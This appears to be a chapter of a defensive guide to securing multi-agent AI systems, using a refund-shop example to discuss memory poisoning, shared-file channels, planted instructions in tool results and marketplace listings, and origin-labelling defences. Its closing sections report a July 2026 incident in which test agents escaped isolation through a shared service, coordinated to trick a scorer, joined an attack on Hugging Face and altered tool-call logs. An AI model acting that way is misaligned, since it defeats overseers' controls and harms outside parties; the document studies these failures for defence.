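Old permissions can also stay in an agent's memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) gave agents a withdrawn policy that allowed a dangerous action and a current one that banned it. The agents used the dangerous tool in 17.2 percent of trials, and a safeguard at the tool left that figure unchanged. Filtering out the withdrawn policy before the agents read it cut the figure to 2.2 percent. A check at the tool therefore also has to consult the current approval, and the shop should clear old approvals from what its agents read.

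When the manager changes her mind, the agents may no longer control some of the work. For example, the Payments agent might have already queued the $120 for the bank. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that even if the shop cancels the task, revokes the token and shuts down the agent's program, the queued payment could still go out. A2A and MCP treat cancellation as a request, so it doesn't guarantee that everything has stopped.

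Their solution puts a barrier at the last service that can still refuse the action. It also accounts for all work already on its way and reports whether the old permission is fully closed, still active or uncertain. A missing reply counts as uncertain. In their tests, a scheduled action went ahead in all three runs that only cancelled the task or retired its permission, and was blocked in both runs that added the barrier. If the bank has already accepted the $120, the barrier can't stop the payment, and the shop has to ask for the money back.

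## Paths outside the checked messages

The allow-list, signatures, budgets and provenance checks act only on the messages and tool calls that pass through them. Suppose the Reader saves its summaries in a folder that all five agents share, and the Payments agent reads one. The sentence about $900 reaches the Payments agent's model even though no agent sent it a message. The allow-list has no sender and receiver to compare, the file has no signature, the hop counter doesn't change, and nothing records that the sentence came from a customer's email.

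### Shared files and settings

Agents can exchange information through a shared store even if nobody tells them it is shared. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents with a store for scratch notes found and used one another's results within 20 steps. They may not have intended to communicate, since under one version of the instructions GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 runs where other agents could see it and in all 50 where they couldn't. A Reader that keeps notes only for itself could therefore pass planted text to another agent.

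Settings files are more dangerous than notes. If an agent loads its standing instructions from a file that the Reader can edit, the customer's sentence can end up among the developer's instructions, which models are trained to rank above ordinary messages.

A read-only mount prevents this by letting an agent open a folder but not change anything in it. The shop could mount all settings this way, including the allow-list, and give each agent its own folder to write in. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes mathematical research agents that use separate folders in this way, so later agents can't overwrite earlier work and every file can be traced to the agent that wrote it.

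Separate folders show which agent wrote a file but not where its words came from, because the $900 would be in the Reader's folder under the Reader's name. Ordinary code should therefore store the session, hop count and provenance label with each file. When one agent opens another's file, the code should check the allow-list and count a hop, as it would for a message.

### Long-term memory

Many agents save notes during one session and add the relevant ones to their prompts in later sessions. Suppose a customer emails in March that all future refunds should go to a new account, and the Reader saves this as a customer preference. In October, the Coordinator finds the note while settling order 81. By then, the note looks like something the shop's own agents established, and they no longer connect it with the customer's email.

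In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long, multi-session tasks. Planted instructions affected all five, but to very different degrees. Memory is hard to protect because agents write to it constantly. An attacker gets text into memory by the same path that agents use to save helpful notes (*SMSR*, 2026). If several users share a store, one user's text can affect everyone else's sessions.

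Disabling agents' memory may not stop them from passing goals to later agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some agents that had been storing such goals switched to shared files when their memory was disabled.

### Binding a memory to its origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes giving each memory a permanent label when an agent saves it. A monitor outside the model chooses the label based on the channel the text came through, never on the text itself. Content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action. An agent's own note can only inform an action, and outside content, such as the customer's email, can't support one at all.

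As in CaMeL, the label also applies to anything made from the labelled text, such as a summary of the email or the output of a trusted tool that received it as input. Before a payment, the monitor applies this rule:

```
value = the account that would receive the money
allow if no outside memory suggested this value
allow if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it
allow if the user has approved this exact payment, and use up the approval
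otherwise refuse
```

In the shop, the account from March would need either confirmation from two sources, such as the customer register and the bank, or the manager's approval of this particular payment. Two tables in the same database would count as one source.

Louck's rule guarantees that outside content can't cause a consequential action, such as a payment, without one of these confirmations. The guarantee assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly and that the attacker controls neither the user's approvals nor two independent sources. Louck checked the rule with a computer search of all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memories and up to two sessions. A further argument extends the result to larger systems, but part of that argument was done by hand.

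Louck then compared the design with other kinds of defence on eight language models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that led to the harmful action. In the laundered attacks, the agent summarised the planted text, a trusted tool repeated it, or the attacker planted several copies that seemed to confirm one another.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
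| Scores how trustworthy a memory looks | 0 | 68 |
| Tracks what each memory was made from | 0 | 47 |
| Tracks sources within one session, like CaMeL | 84 | 68 |
| Louck's origin labels | 0 | 0 |

The CaMeL-like defence did no better than having no defence because Louck assumed that it treats all stored memory as clean. The result shows the danger of dropping labels between sessions, but not how CaMeL would perform if a developer saved the labels. Louck's own defence scored zeros largely because the test supplied correct labels. A trial with Mem0, a memory system that rewrites notes as it stores them, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50 percent of 96 runs without the labels and in none of 96 with them.

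The check takes about 1.3 microseconds, while having a model judge a memory takes about two seconds. The larger burden is on the user's time, because somebody has to approve any action based on outside information that two trusted sources can't confirm. Louck didn't measure how often a real business would need these approvals.

The labels don't stop false information from affecting an answer, so the Mailer could still write something untrue to a customer. Louck also leaves out memory shared between agents. The shop would need one monitor to handle all access to that memory, so that the Payments agent sees the label on a note the Reader saved. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared memory that records where each entry came from, who may read it and which version is current.

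### Tool results

A tool can also carry one agent's words to another. If the Records agent adds a comment to order 81 and the Payments agent looks up the order, the comment arrives as a database result. The database can sign the result, but the signature doesn't show who wrote the comment.

Louck's rule that a tool's output is no more trustworthy than its input works for a tool that translates or summarises. A database also returns text that other people and agents stored earlier, so it needs a label on each field. When Louck set the defence that tracks the sources of each memory to refuse anything of unclear origin, 74 percent of attacks still succeeded if a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text.

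Directories of agents have the same weakness. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), Louck planted an instruction in a marketplace's description of a payment service that told agents to send money to the attacker's account. The attack worked in 99 to 100 percent of trials with GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral, in 68 percent with GPT-4o, and in none with three other models, including Claude 3 Haiku. The signatures in such an attack are valid and the records look normal. Louck notes that a list of permitted payment accounts would help, but none of the three platforms studied had one by default.

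### Approved outside services

A network rule that approves a website usually allows every account on that site. Help Net Security describes a test in which Mandiant's staff got a company's AI assistant to copy sensitive internal code to a GitHub account they controlled. The network allowed the transfer because the company had approved GitHub as a destination and the rule did not check which account received the code.

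To restore it, the shop's rules should name the account as well as the site. A gateway can check the account if it can read the requests. The gateway should also hold the login details and ignore any that an agent supplies, so that the agent can't log in to a different account with details from an attacker.

Two agents that can reach the same outside service can use it to communicate. In the shop, the Mailer sends emails and the Reader opens them. If the Mailer copies a planted sentence into a message that comes back to the shop's inbox, perhaps in a customer's reply, the Reader opens it as new mail. The hop count restarts at zero, and the earlier session's records no longer apply. A reference number in each outgoing email would let the shop connect a reply to the earlier session, but a customer could remove the number or start a new thread.

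### New sessions

Session budgets reset with each session, so an attacker who can trigger five sessions could still collect the $900 in payments of $180. The shop can prevent this with a second ledger that totals each user's spending across sessions.

In the refund example, the user is the manager. If she approves 50 refunds a day, her daily limit has to be in the thousands of dollars, so one thief could steal a large amount without exceeding it. The shop should therefore also set a limit for each customer and each order.

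Some sessions start without a person, for example when an agent schedules a task for the next morning. The scheduler should save the original user, the hop count and the remaining budget with the task, and the new session should continue from those values. Otherwise, an agent that has run out of calls could get more by scheduling the rest of its work.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the tests launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents all got software packages from the same internal service, and as far as METR understands, nobody had designed this service to keep its users apart.

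Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the service, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. No outsider had planted an instruction. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

In terms of the refund example, OpenAI had an allow-list with no entries, since no agent was supposed to contact any other. Even the strictest possible list didn't help, because it didn't cover the shared service.

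OpenAI had already tried to close this route. It says in its August 2026 technical report that agents had used the service as a message board since May, using a login that many of them shared. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

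According to METR, resetting an agent's container returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. Wiping shared storage between runs would have removed that material.

A tighter budget might have reduced the problem, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. But nobody has rerun the test with a tighter budget, which would also have cut short the long attempts the test was meant to measure.

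### Listing shared resources first

The shop needs an inventory of shared resources before it writes its allow-list, because the list can separate two agents only if nothing else connects them. Suppose it adds an Intake coordinator between the Reader and the Payments agent, and pays a manager to read every summary. If agents on both sides still use the same folder, an attack can spread through it without passing the manager's review.

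For each resource, the shop should record which agents can write to it and which can read from it, then draw an arrow from every writer to every other reader. A folder that all five agents can read and write adds 20 arrows. If only the Reader can write to it, it adds 4.

| Shared resource | Who can write | Who can read | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries folder | All five agents | All five agents | Only the Reader writes, and only the Coordinator reads |
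| Order database | The Records agent, and customers through delivery notes | The Records and Payments agents | Label each field with its source |
| Memory store | All five agents | All five agents | Separate the agents' notes and store origin labels |
| Email | The Mailer and anyone outside | The Reader | Treat all incoming mail as outside content |

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) makes a similar point about privacy. Memory both stores data and carries it elsewhere, and a remembered fact needs different protection from a database row. An inventory that lists only what each resource stores would therefore miss some of the routes data can take.

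Default settings can create connections that nobody planned. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined 70 files of code and documentation from systems that run agents in parallel. In one test, agents in separate containers shared a default network, and all three test markers passed between them. The shop can run the same check by having one agent save a harmless code word and testing whether the other agents can find it.

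### What monitoring can add

Monitoring can reveal routes that the inventory missed. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant recommends recording agents' calls between applications, their access to sensitive data and their outgoing network traffic. The shop could also record who writes and reads each shared file, and raise an alert when an agent opens a file written by another agent it isn't allowed to contact. It could add a fake order that no refund needs and raise an alert if any agent opens it, since that agent would be acting outside its task.

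But alerts only help if someone acts on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the package service as a message board. They decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the significance of the messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

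Agents may also tamper with the records. METR found altered records of tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The changes it noticed were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. The shop should therefore collect its logs at the gateway and the shared stores, where the agents can't edit them.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work. The company judges in hindsight that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The shop could use the same rule for payments, as long as someone who can stop them is on duty.
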